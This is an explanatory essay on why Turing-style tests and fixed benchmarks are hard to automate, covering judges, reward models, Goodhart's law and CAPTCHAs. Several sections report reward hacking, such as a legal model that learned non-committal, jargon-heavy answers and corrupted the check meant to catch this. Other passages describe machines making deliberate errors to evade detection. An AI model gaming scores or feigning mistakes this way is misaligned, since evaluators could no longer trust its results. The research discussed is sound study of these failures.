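# Why Turing-style tests are hard to automate: adversarial judging and the problem of fixed benchmarks

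## What is a Turing-style test, and what would it mean to automate one?

In a Turing-style test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers alone. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the original version in 1950, and researchers have since devised many variants, from chat competitions to the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Most tests of artificial intelligence today instead use a computer to put the same questions to every system and mark the answers. Whether a computer could also replace the judge in a Turing-style test, and what the test would lose if it did, depends on what the judge does.

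### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, whom Turing called "witnesses", and must decide which is the man, knowing them only as X and Y. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, although the man can claim to be truthful too. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The interpretation that later became standard drops gender and has a machine and a person both claim to be human.

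Everything passes between the rooms as typed text. Turing wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones, so a machine needs neither artificial skin nor a voice. The interrogator cannot demand practical demonstrations but can ask almost anything else, and Turing's own samples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. His imaginary witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gets it wrong by a hundred. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts a BBC radio discussion from two years later in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Asked what the judge might put to the machine, Turing answered "Anything", and added that the questions need not really be questions,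 any more than those in a law court are.

In his 1950 paper, Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a prediction about the year 2000, not part of the criterion. Some later discussions nevertheless turned it into a pass mark, requiring a machine to fool only 30% of its interrogators. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) treats that threshold as arbitrary and prefers 50%, the accuracy of guessing. On the radio, Turing was much more cautious and thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.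 The two forecasts need not conflict, since five minutes with an average interrogator is a much easier test.

### One witness or two

In a three-party test, the interrogator questions two witnesses, one human and one machine, and says which is the human. In a two-party test, the interrogator questions only one witness. Turing described both. In his 1950 paper, he compares the two-party version to a viva voce, an oral exam that shows whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In the broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a jury replaces the single interrogator, judges quite a number of times, and sometimes faces a man instead of a machine.

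The three-party form is probably harder for the machine to pass. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, observe that it lets the interrogator compare the machine directly with a real person, whereas a two-party judge has only a mental picture of how people behave. The interrogator also knows that one witness in every pair is a machine. In a two-party test where half the witnesses are machines, a judge who believes that every witness is human is right half the time, and every machine "passes".

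For that reason, how often judges in a two-party test call a machine human means little unless we also know how often they call real people human. Wellyanto and colleagues cite earlier work by Jones and Bergen in which judges called real people human 66% of the time. The best version of GPT-4 fell well short of that, at 49.7% of games. GPT-4 is OpenAI's language model, a program that produces text after learning from a large body of writing. Three-party tests avoid the problem because a judge who calls the machine human must also call a real person a machine.

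### What a pass means

A convenient measure of the judge's success is the distinguishing advantage, which Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, adapt from cryptography. If *p* is the probability that the judge gives the right answer, and the two possible answers are equally likely to be right, then

*d* = *p* − 1/2.

A judge who is right in 68 games out of 100 has an estimated advantage of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect judge has 0.5. Turing's forecast for the year 2000 amounts to an advantage of at most 0.20. A judge who is right in only 30 games out of 100 has an advantage of −0.20. That judge has found a difference but misread it, since reversing the verdicts would make 70 of them right.

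A machine passes when the advantage is close enough to zero, meaning that judges fail to find a difference. This result is hard to interpret because judges can also fail for reasons unrelated to the machine, such as guessing at random or playing too few games. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate a member of their own team and had 20 of that person's friends and colleagues question both. The interrogators picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, an advantage of 0.15. Guessing alone would produce a split at least that uneven in about a quarter of such experiments, so the team treats the result as only suggestive. The same 65% over a thousand rounds would leave little doubt that the interrogators could tell the two apart.

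Turing wrote that one could use several interrogators and compile statistics. In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) goes further and interprets the "average interrogator" of Turing's 1950 paper as a mathematical abstraction, the mean of many people's judgments.

Running more games does not make up for inattentive judges, so a study also needs a weak control machine that any competent judge should catch. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. In their five-minute games, interrogators picked the human over ELIZA 77% of the time, an advantage of 0.27. If they had missed ELIZA too, we could have learned very little from the main result, that interrogators could not reliably pick out the human against some recent language models. But catching ELIZA only shows that judges can detect a difference as large as ELIZA's. They may still miss a subtler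 one that better questions would have revealed.

There is no obvious limit to how much a judge's questions could improve. Mitropolsky and colleagues consider a much stricter standard, under which the imitator's replies must have the same statistical distribution as the target's, whatever has come before in the conversation. They conclude that there is no good way to test this, since there may be infinitely many conversations to try. Someone has to choose which ones to try, so passing always means passing against a particular judge. *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) points out that when an imitator fools a judge, the imitator may be good, the judge may be bad, or both. Adversarial judging, in which the judge chooses questions to expose the machine and adapts them to its earlier answers, makes a bad judge a less likely explanation.

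### Three parts that a computer can take over

Running such a test consists of choosing the questions, giving the verdict and computing the score. A computer can take over any of these tasks without the others, and each substitution changes the test differently.

Suppose an interrogator asks what the witness had for breakfast, and the witness types, "Burnt toast, the grill's been dead since Monday." A person would probably want to know how a dead grill burnt the toast, but a program working down a fixed list would move on and ask for a favourite film. Automated questioning can be more flexible, as in the experiments of Mitropolsky and colleagues, where language models asked the questions and could follow up on the answers.

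Another option is to leave the questions to a person and automate only the verdict. Suppose the interrogator asks, "What does your left shoe smell of?" and the witness replies, "lol why. feet??" A program reads the finished transcript, finds slang, lower-case letters and a doubled question mark, and returns the verdict "human". It would return the same verdict for a machine instructed to type carelessly. This program is a displaced judge, one who reads a finished transcript and cannot ask anything. People can also be displaced judges, and a machine can judge without being displaced. In a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that a website sets before letting a visitor in, a machine both sets the task and decides the result. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* counts the CAPTCHA among the best-known Turing-style tests, with a machine in the interrogator's role. It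 also needs no human witness because, as Hernández-Orallo notes, it doesn't compare the visitor with anyone, which is why the whole procedure can run unattended.

A program can safely compute the score of a Turing-style test if it only counts how often the judge was right. Replacing the judge's verdict with a scoring rule changes what the test measures. Suppose the question is, "Which weighs more, a kilo of feathers or a kilo of lead?" and the witness replies, "Ha, my uncle does that one every Christmas." A human judge might take this as fair evidence that the witness is a person. A program that awards a point for the words "the same" would give the reply nothing, because it measures agreement with an answer key, not whether the witness is a person.

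### The claim in dispute

The simplest way to automate all three is with a fixed benchmark, a set of questions and a scoring rule that stay the same for every system tested. One reason to want this is reliability. Hernández-Orallo objects to the standard Turing test partly because its open-ended conversation makes measurement unreliable, since interrogators who ask different things may in effect be running different tests. Another reason is to save human time. Each game in a three-party test occupies two people, so a million five-minute games would take about 167,000 hours of human time, or more than eighty working years. A computer can check a million short answers against a key in seconds.

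The speed of automated scoring is also the source of the worry about it. Much of modern artificial intelligence consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. A learning procedure changes those values little by little to raise or lower a number called the training objective. If a computer can produce a score quickly enough, the score can serve as the objective or guide the choice of one. Turing described learning as "a search for a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher", and allowed that some other criterion might replace the teacher. Such a search stops at whatever behaviour satisfies the criterion, even if it isn't what the teacher wanted.

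Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems optimise for it. A school that knows next year's examination questions can raise its marks without teaching the subject any better. Similarly, Hernández-Orallo describes systems that reached "superhuman" benchmark scores by exploiting obscure statistical properties of the data, and researchers who replace each beaten benchmark with a harder one. SQuAD 2.0 replaced SQuAD 1.1, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and SuperGLUE replaced the language benchmark GLUE. Some of this turnover reflects real progress. Either way, once the leading systems all score near the top, which researchers call saturation, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

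Applied to Turing-style tests, the claim is that automating part of a test makes that part easy to repeat and therefore easier to optimise against, so an automated judge gradually becomes worse at detecting machines. Critics reply that a judge can learn too. In generative adversarial networks, one network produces imitations while another learns to distinguish them from real examples, and each improves against the other. Hernández-Orallo proposes replacing human judges with machines that improve in the same way as the evaluation proceeds. Mitropolsky and colleagues likewise stress that their game has no fixed set of questions to memorise and that stronger imitators demand more of their detectors. They even suggest that the game might one day serve as a training objective, which would put the supposed defect to use. The critics' reply is a good one as long as the judge keeps pace with the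 imitators, since a judge that stops learning becomes a fixed target again, however clever its questions were.

An older argument holds that learning to pass a broad enough test amounts to acquiring the ability. Turing used it against the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had denied that a machine could do more than signal feelings artificially. Turing imagined a machine answering questions about its own sonnet, explaining why "a winter's day" would not do in place of "a summer's day", and doubted that Jefferson would still call it "an easy contrivance". According to IEEE Spectrum, he and the mathematician Max Newman made a related point in the 1952 broadcast, that a machine searching through stored conversations for a suitable reply might need thousands of millions of years. If this argument is right, Goodhart's law applies most strongly when the questions are narrow and a shortcut is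 easier to find than the ability, and less as the questions broaden and shortcuts take more work than the ability itself. The dispute is then about whether a learning procedure finds a shortcut or the ability first.

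## Why does a test that a computer can score tend to be learned by neural networks?

An automated test can score a neural network's attempts millions of times a day, and training can use those scores as its objective. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that being able to check solutions is equivalent to having a training environment, so AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. This conclusion is too strong for some tasks, but automated scores can train a network, even when the original judge is a person.

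### Three routes from a score to a behaviour

The most direct way for a network to learn such a test is to train on the score itself. If the score changes smoothly with the network's adjustable values, a computer can calculate whether slightly increasing each value would raise or lower the score, and by how much. It then moves all the values a small step in the direction that improves the score and repeats the calculation. This procedure, called gradient descent, is how language models first learn to predict the next word of human writing. Hernández-Orallo notes that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words, is a very common automatic metric, although in 2020 developers of conversational systems still treated human judgments as the ground truth.

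When a program awards a point for the words "the same", the score doesn't change smoothly, because an answer either contains them or doesn't. Reinforcement learning gets round this by adjusting how likely each answer is. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the network writes 16 answers to the same question. The procedure subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one answer scores 1 and the other fifteen score 0, the successful answer gets about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. Training then makes the successful answer more likely and the others slightly less so, regardless of why the successful answer scored well.

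Selection requires even less, because someone only has to produce many versions of a model, score them all and keep the best. *Turing Learning* (Li, Gauci and Groß, 2016) used a form of selection to work out the rules that a swarm follows. Candidate models of the swarm competed over many generations against classifiers whose task was to distinguish them from the real swarm, and the researchers never had to define a measure of similarity. Selection can also be applied to the instructions a model receives, leaving the network unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes one altered prompt that raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary, without making the model more precise at finding defects. The simplest form of selection, best-of-*n*, changes neither the network nor the instructions. The model writes *n* answers and a program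 keeps the one with the highest score.

Neither method is practical if every score costs five minutes of a person's time. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human verdicts and train a second network, a reward model, to predict them. The usual formula turns the reward model's scores for two answers, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into the probability that a person prefers the first:

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

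If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, it predicts a 73% chance that a judge would prefer the first. Once these predictions are good enough, developers can optimise against the reward model by reinforcement learning or selection, without further human judging. Human judges therefore protect a test less than one might expect, because anyone who keeps the transcripts and verdicts of a Turing-style test, or the votes from a crowd-voted leaderboard, has the data to train a model that imitates the judges.

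### What a machine learns from a judge

A copied judge can also keep learning, as in the generative adversarial networks that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). One network, the generator, produces imitations. The other, the discriminator *D*, is a displaced judge that returns the probability that an item is genuine. The original experiments used pictures of digits, faces and objects, but the mathematics is the same for messages.

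Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that a person sends the message *x*, and *m*(*x*) the probability that the machine does. The objective is

*V* = Σ *h*(*x*) log *D*(*x*) + Σ *m*(*x*) log(1 − *D*(*x*)),

where both sums run over all possible messages. The first sum is high when the judge gives human messages a high probability of being human, and the second is high when it gives machine messages a low one. Training adjusts the judge to raise *V* and the machine to lower it, which makes the game a minimax problem: the machine minimises the most that the judge can achieve.

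For a fixed machine, we can find the best judge one message at a time. The value *y* = *D*(*x*) should maximise *h* log *y* + *m* log(1 − *y*). Setting the derivative *h*/*y* − *m*/(1 − *y*) to zero gives

*D*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) / (*h*(*x*) + *m*(*x*)).

The best judge thus returns the share of such messages that come from people, assuming that people and machines send equally many. Goodfellow and colleagues substitute this judge into *V* and show that the lowest value the machine can reach is −log 4. It reaches this minimum only if *m* equals *h* for every message, in which case the judge always returns 1/2.

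To turn the probability into a verdict, the best judge says "human" whenever *h*(*x*) is larger than *m*(*x*). This verdict is right with probability ½ Σ max(*h*(*x*), *m*(*x*)). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them, so the judge's accuracy works out at

1/2 + TV/2, where TV = ½ Σ |*h*(*x*) − *m*(*x*)|.

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they never overlap. The best possible judge of a single answer has a distinguishing advantage of TV/2.

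Suppose typos appear in 60% of human messages and 10% of machine messages, and the judge looks at nothing else. Then the total variation distance (TV) is ½(|0.6 − 0.1| + |0.4 − 0.9|) = 0.5, and the best judge is right 75% of the time. This judge says "human" when there is a typo and "machine" when there isn't, which is correct for 60% of human messages and 90% of machine messages, an average of 75%. The optimal discriminator returns 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 for a message with a typo and 0.4/1.3 ≈ 0.31 for one without.

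Because of the gap between those two values, training pushes the machine to make more typos, which make it look more human. When its typo rate reaches 60%, TV falls to zero and the judge is right 50% of the time. Before training, the typos in ten independent messages would have let the judge reach about 97% accuracy, but afterwards ten messages help no more than one. Yet the machine has improved only at making typos, and if it claims that a dead grill burnt its toast, it still can't explain how.

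A judge who never changes is in an even worse position, because training against that judge has no reason to stop at 60%.

| Machine's typo rate | Accuracy of a judge who keeps the old rule | Accuracy of the best judge who uses typos |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 30% | 70% |

If the machine puts a typo in every message, it always passes as human, while the old rule accepts only 60% of real people. A judge who relearned the cue would notice that only people send messages without typos, and would recover to 70% accuracy. This supports the critics who say that a judge can keep learning, at least while the machine makes typos more often than people do. Once the machine's typo rate settles at 60%, the same as people's, typos no longer help the judge, who needs a different cue.

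Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that the machine ends up matching people rests on two strong assumptions: the networks have unlimited capacity, and the judge reaches its best after every change in the machine. Neither is guaranteed for real networks, and the team relied on the good performance of such networks in practice. They also warn that a machine trained for too long against an outdated judge can collapse into producing the same few outputs. A chatbot might similarly settle on one charming evasion that works on everybody, and a judge who reads only one transcript could not notice the repetition.

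Surface cues cause similar trouble outside toy examples. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a score that measured surface features of expertise. The model's answers grew longer, with more citations and jargon, and never committed to anything. The paper proves that staying non-committal was the best policy because the score did not penalise abstaining. Training also corrupted the diagnostic score meant to catch this behaviour.

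### Optimising against a copy of human judgment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how long one can safely train against a reward model that imitates a judge. They used language models from the GPT-3 family, which are now several generations old. Consulting people at every stage was too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place, and its "gold" score counted as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the team used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-*n*, and measured how the gold score changed.

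The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used *d*, the square root of a standard measure of how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the original model. For best-of-*n*, the measure under the square root is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it grows slowly: about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. The gold score followed

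*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the entire gain has gone. The team chose this formula from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then checked it at 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact. Larger proxies and more comparisons produced better gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

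Random errors in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's score were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, the gold score would still rise, though some of the optimisation would be wasted on noise. They attribute the fall mainly to optimisation pushing answers outside the range that the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping.

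The peak depends on the reward model as well as the amount of training, and a fall is not inevitable. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-*n* to an auction, where the winning bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item's value most. The more answers a program scores, the more likely it is that the winner was chosen because of an error in its score. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, true quality can only rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a simple case with no decline, in which a proxy adds the same constant to every true score, so every score is wrong but the answers are still ranked correctly.

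The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) nevertheless describes this rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as a reward model chose from more and more answers. Lowering the scores of answers that differed from those the reward model usually saw kept accuracy rising.

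Yang and colleagues found the pattern without training a separate reward model. Their training judge, the language model GPT-4o mini, checked medical answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked answers to a different set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge is also a model and may be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises.

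More human verdicts make for a better copy, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted drift from the original model. Whichever runs out first sets the limit, so allowing more drift than the comparisons can support is an invitation to over-optimise. Taken literally, the formula means that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The team tested the effect of *M* with a gold model of 70 billion values and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula fitted well, although for the smallest proxies plain log *M* fitted about equally well. They didn't test it with human preferences or by actually training a language model against the proxies.

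Collecting new verdicts during training also helps. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount.

In a Turing-style test, a machine can therefore beat a copied judge without beating the people it imitates. The copy's scores may keep rising long after a fresh human interrogator would have noticed the answers getting worse. The copy is then a poor test of this machine, even if it was accurate at the start. The experiments don't show that people would do better, though, because their gold judges were also models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people can also prefer answers that only appear to give them what they want.

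### Years of reuse did not spoil ImageNet

If any computable score invites this kind of trouble, ImageNet, the best-known benchmark in image recognition, should have suffered badly. It is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for almost a decade researchers tried new designs on the same test pictures and kept what worked. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether the resulting progress was real. They built new tests for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran old and new models on both the original and the new tests.

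Accuracy dropped by 11–14% on the new ImageNet test and 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 test. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the later models, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test, kept their lead. On average, each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If the later gains had come from fitting the particular pictures in the old test, they should have shrunk on new ones.

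Recht and colleagues instead suspect that their new pictures were slightly harder. When they chose the pictures that human annotators had most often matched to the right label, average accuracy was about 2% higher than on the original test. They can't rule out that reuse lowered every model's new score by a similar amount, since that would leave the ranking unchanged. Even so, the study is good evidence against the view that repeated use makes a public test worthless.

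Part of the explanation may be that models learn little about a test when people select among them by hand. ImageNet models were trained on separate pictures, and the test score only influenced which versions people kept. Recht and colleagues suggest that this limited contact may have protected the test, or that the models were too similar for anyone to pick one that happened to suit the old pictures. A learning procedure that uses the score at every step fits a model to the test much more strongly. Contamination, where the test questions end up in the training data, can let a model learn them directly, without any selection.

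The re-test uses new questions of the same kind, so it exposes memorised answers but doesn't expose a shortcut that works on all questions of that kind. A model that recognises cows by the grass around them will do well on any new set of photographs in which cows stand on grass. A machine that has learned to make typos in 60% of its messages will fool the typo judge in new conversations as easily as in old ones. An adversarial judge would look for cases where the shortcut fails, such as a cow on a beach.

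### Is learning a broad test the same as having the ability?

Some people think that learning a broad test is the same as having the ability it tests, so they can accept that networks learn tests and deny that this is a problem. Goodfellow and colleagues' theorem gives this view some support, because a machine can do perfectly against the best judge only by matching people exactly. If it matched them after every possible conversation, no questioning could expose it, and it would be hard to name a conversational ability that it lacked.

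The argument is strongest when the score is exact. A program that checks mathematical proofs accepts only correct ones, so a network that keeps scoring well on new theorems can prove theorems, regardless of how it learned to. Goodhart's law barely applies here, because the measure and the thing measured are almost the same.

When answers are open-ended, the scoring has to be as broad as the questions. Yang and colleagues note that many rubrics contain the same generic criteria, such as "well-organized". A model can satisfy that criterion by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content, so the shortcut earns more points as the questions cover more topics. To test whether fixed criteria were part of the problem, the team randomly dropped some of them from the score at each training step. This made the rubric harder to exploit and reduced the largest model's decline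 on the science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4, but did not eliminate it.

The same experiment also partly supports the objection. For the first 240 steps on the medical questions, both judges' scores rose, which Yang and colleagues interpret as real improvement. The model first learned something useful from optimising the score, and shortcuts became dominant later. In the typo example, the shortcut comes first because adding typos is easier than learning anything about the world. Training on a score can therefore be useful at first and harmful later, and finding when this changes requires a judge from outside the training, because the score alone doesn't show it.

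In a Turing-style test, the judge can learn from an exact score, because the experimenter knows which witness was the machine. But the machine's score depends on what the judge notices, so the machine learns only the parts of human conversation that the judge's questions test.

### Easy to check, hard to learn

A computable score can also be almost useless for learning. A computer can check a password quickly, but every wrong guess gets the same score, even if only one letter is wrong. A password of ten lower-case letters has about 141 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about four and a half years. Hernández-Orallo refers to a wider class of computer science problems whose solutions are quick to verify but, unless a famous conjecture is wrong, much harder to find. He adds that for tests of intelligence, producing a question, answering it and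 checking the answer are separate tasks, and any of them can be the hardest.

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when success is rare. If all 16 answers in a group score zero, each score equals the average and the network has nothing to learn from. With a one-in-a-million chance of success per answer, only about one group in 62,500 would contain a success. A smooth score doesn't always help, because Goodfellow and colleagues found that early in training, when the imitations are poor, the discriminator can reject them so confidently that the objective becomes nearly flat. They fixed this by training the generator to raise log *D* instead of lowering log(1 − *D*), which gives a much stronger signal and leaves the end point of the game unchanged.

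The usual solution for a task with rare successes is partial credit, such as a point for each correct step, but partial credit is a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies again. If a skilled interrogator catches a machine every time, the verdicts provide no signal for improvement. If the interrogator also rates how human each reply seemed, the machine can be trained to raise those ratings, but adding typos may be the quickest way to do so.

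## What happened when Turing-style tests were given fixed questions or automatic scores?

Between 1997 and 2017, researchers made four well-known attempts to automate part of a Turing-style test. The Minimum Intelligent Signal Test and the Winograd Schema Challenge replaced conversation with short questions that have agreed answers. With CAPTCHAs, a computer both generated and graded the puzzles. ADEM was a neural network that learned to rate replies in a conversation as people would. All four gave quick and cheap scores, but a high score meant less than the designers had hoped.

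### Yes or no: the Minimum Intelligent Signal Test

Chris McKinstry, a Canadian computer consultant, objected that the Turing test gives only a pass or a fail, which doesn't help someone improve a machine that is still far from passing. In *Minimum Intelligent Signal Test* (1997), he proposed a test consisting only of yes/no questions whose answers people agree on. *The Minimum Intelligent Signal Test (MIST)* (Łupkowski and Jurowska, 2019) lists fifty of them, including "Is wood harder than diamond?" and "Do people sometimes lie?" A machine can't dodge such a question by changing the subject, and a computer can mark the answers against the human consensus.

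A machine's score is the fraction of its answers that match the consensus, and guessing gives about 50%. McKinstry called a machine intelligent if its score differed statistically from guessing in either direction, since a machine has to know the answers to get nearly all of them wrong. This is a very low standard. With 100 questions, 61 matches are enough at the usual 5% significance level. With a million questions, the number McKinstry hoped to collect by 2000, a score of 50.1% would be enough. To call a machine as intelligent as an average human, he required a score statistically indistinguishable from an average person's.

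McKinstry openly wanted the score to serve as a training objective. He expected a neural network given simple feedback on a very large collection of questions to discover common sense by itself, much as a CAT scanner combines measurements from many angles into an image of the object scanned. On this argument, a program that learns to pass a broad enough test has the ability being tested. But if the questions are fixed and public, a program can store the answers instead. A million questions of 50 characters each take up about 50 megabytes, less than half the storage of the machine Turing imagined in 1950. Turing and Newman could dismiss a search through stored conversations as impossibly slow, but a program could look up a stored yes or no almost instantly.

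A program may be able to answer a test's questions from statistics about words, even if it hasn't seen the questions beforehand. The cognitive scientist Robert French had argued that some questions would always expose a computer because people answer them from a lifetime of experience, and McKinstry thought such questions ideal for his test. One of French's examples was how well the invented name "Flugly" would suit a teddy bear or a glamorous Hollywood actress. Łupkowski and Jurowska describe an algorithm by Peter Turney that judged how closely phrases were related by sending queries to a search engine and analysing the results. Without any human experience, it gave Flugly 10 out of 10 for the teddy bear and 1 for the actress, as French expected of people. It also scored about 74% on two sets of synonym questions for learners of English. None of these were McKinstry's own questions, so the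 evidence against his test is indirect.

Łupkowski and Jurowska also tested whether people find the answers easy to judge. When 137 people answered the fifty questions, their agreement was 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.05 among another 126 people, who rated answers that supposedly came from a computer program. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the raters chose from five grades and the statistic counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement. The raters' comments are more informative. Asked to rate "yes" as an answer to "Is Napoleon dead?", one replied that a roommate's cat was called Napoleon and was doing fine. An interrogator could ask a follow-up question about the cat, but "no" would be marked wrong under a fixed answer key.

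McKinstry's project to collect questions from the public ran from 2000 to 2005 and did not prove his prediction about common sense. Łupkowski and Jurowska still consider his test one of the best alternatives to Turing's, mainly because its scoring is well defined.

### CAPTCHAs and the open problem behind them

In November 1999, an online poll asked which American university had the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own universities, and each collected more than 21,000 votes, while no other university reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, uses the poll to show why a website might want to admit only people. It defines a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests that most humans can pass but current computer programs can't.

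The paper claims that any program with high success on a CAPTCHA can be used to solve an open problem in artificial intelligence. Yahoo!'s CAPTCHA, for example, picked a word at random, distorted a picture of it and asked the visitor to type the word. The open problem is to read words under those distortions, so a program that keeps typing the right word has solved it. Von Ahn and colleagues call a problem hard if no current program gets more than a set proportion of examples right within a set time, and if researchers agree that one that did better would be difficult to write. To qualify as a CAPTCHA, a test must come with a proof that any program passing it often enough can be used to solve a hard problem. They call this a win-win situation, since either the test keeps machines out or someone solves a useful problem.

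The proof would fail if the test depended on a secret. Von Ahn and colleagues imagine a test in which the test-taker sees a paragraph, either from a secret book or written by a computer, and must say whether it makes sense. Anyone who obtained the book could pass without advancing artificial intelligence. They therefore require the program that generates the test to be public, apart from the random numbers used for each puzzle. Publishing the program strengthens the claim but makes the test easier to learn, because anyone can run the program to produce as many puzzles and answers as a neural network needs for training.

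Whether a problem counts as "hard" also depends on what researchers believe at the time. The team expected such problems to be solved eventually, and noted that websites could then switch to new ones. As long as people do better than machines, a website can also widen the gap by setting several puzzles. A program that passes one puzzle in ten passes two in a row only once in a hundred tries. People also fail more often when there are more puzzles, so the website has to choose a number of puzzles and a pass mark that let most people through and keep most programs out.

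Requiring visitors to pass several puzzles in a row cannot help once bots do better than people. *Video CAPTCHAs* mentions reports of programs passing up to 60% of the puzzles on Microsoft's Hotmail. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) gives bоts' accuracy as 85–100%, mostly above 96%, compared with 50–85% for the people in the study. A person who passes 80% of puzzles gets through three in a row about 51% of the time, while a bot that passes 96% does so about 88% of the time. The website could instead turn away visitors who never make mistakes, but a bot could then make mistakes on purpose, as Turing imagined a machine doing in arithmetic.

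Newer puzzles brought the human advantage back for a while. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested 20 modern types of puzzle, leaving out distorted text because simple programs could already solve it. People passed 93.3% of the time, and every model did much worse. In *COGNITION* (2025), models that process both images and text averaged 42.3% on a first attempt, but scored below 20% on several types of puzzle. In *HLL* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4 averaged 70.4% on ten types of puzzle set among distracting web content. It solved five types every time and the others between 22% and 64% of the time. On uncluttered pages, Claude Opus 4.6 did best but still made mistakes on some types. These studies used different puzzles, so their figures don't form a single trend, but they show how quickly particular types stop working.

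The programs that beat distorted-text tests did gain the ability to read the distortions in use, so the original claim holds in a narrow sense. But that is much less than reading any damaged text that a person can read. Websites wanted to know whether a visitor was human, and reading distorted text was useful evidence of that only while machines couldn't do it. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 users of Google's reCAPTCHAv2, concludes that this and similar systems should be retired.

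### The Winograd Schema Challenge

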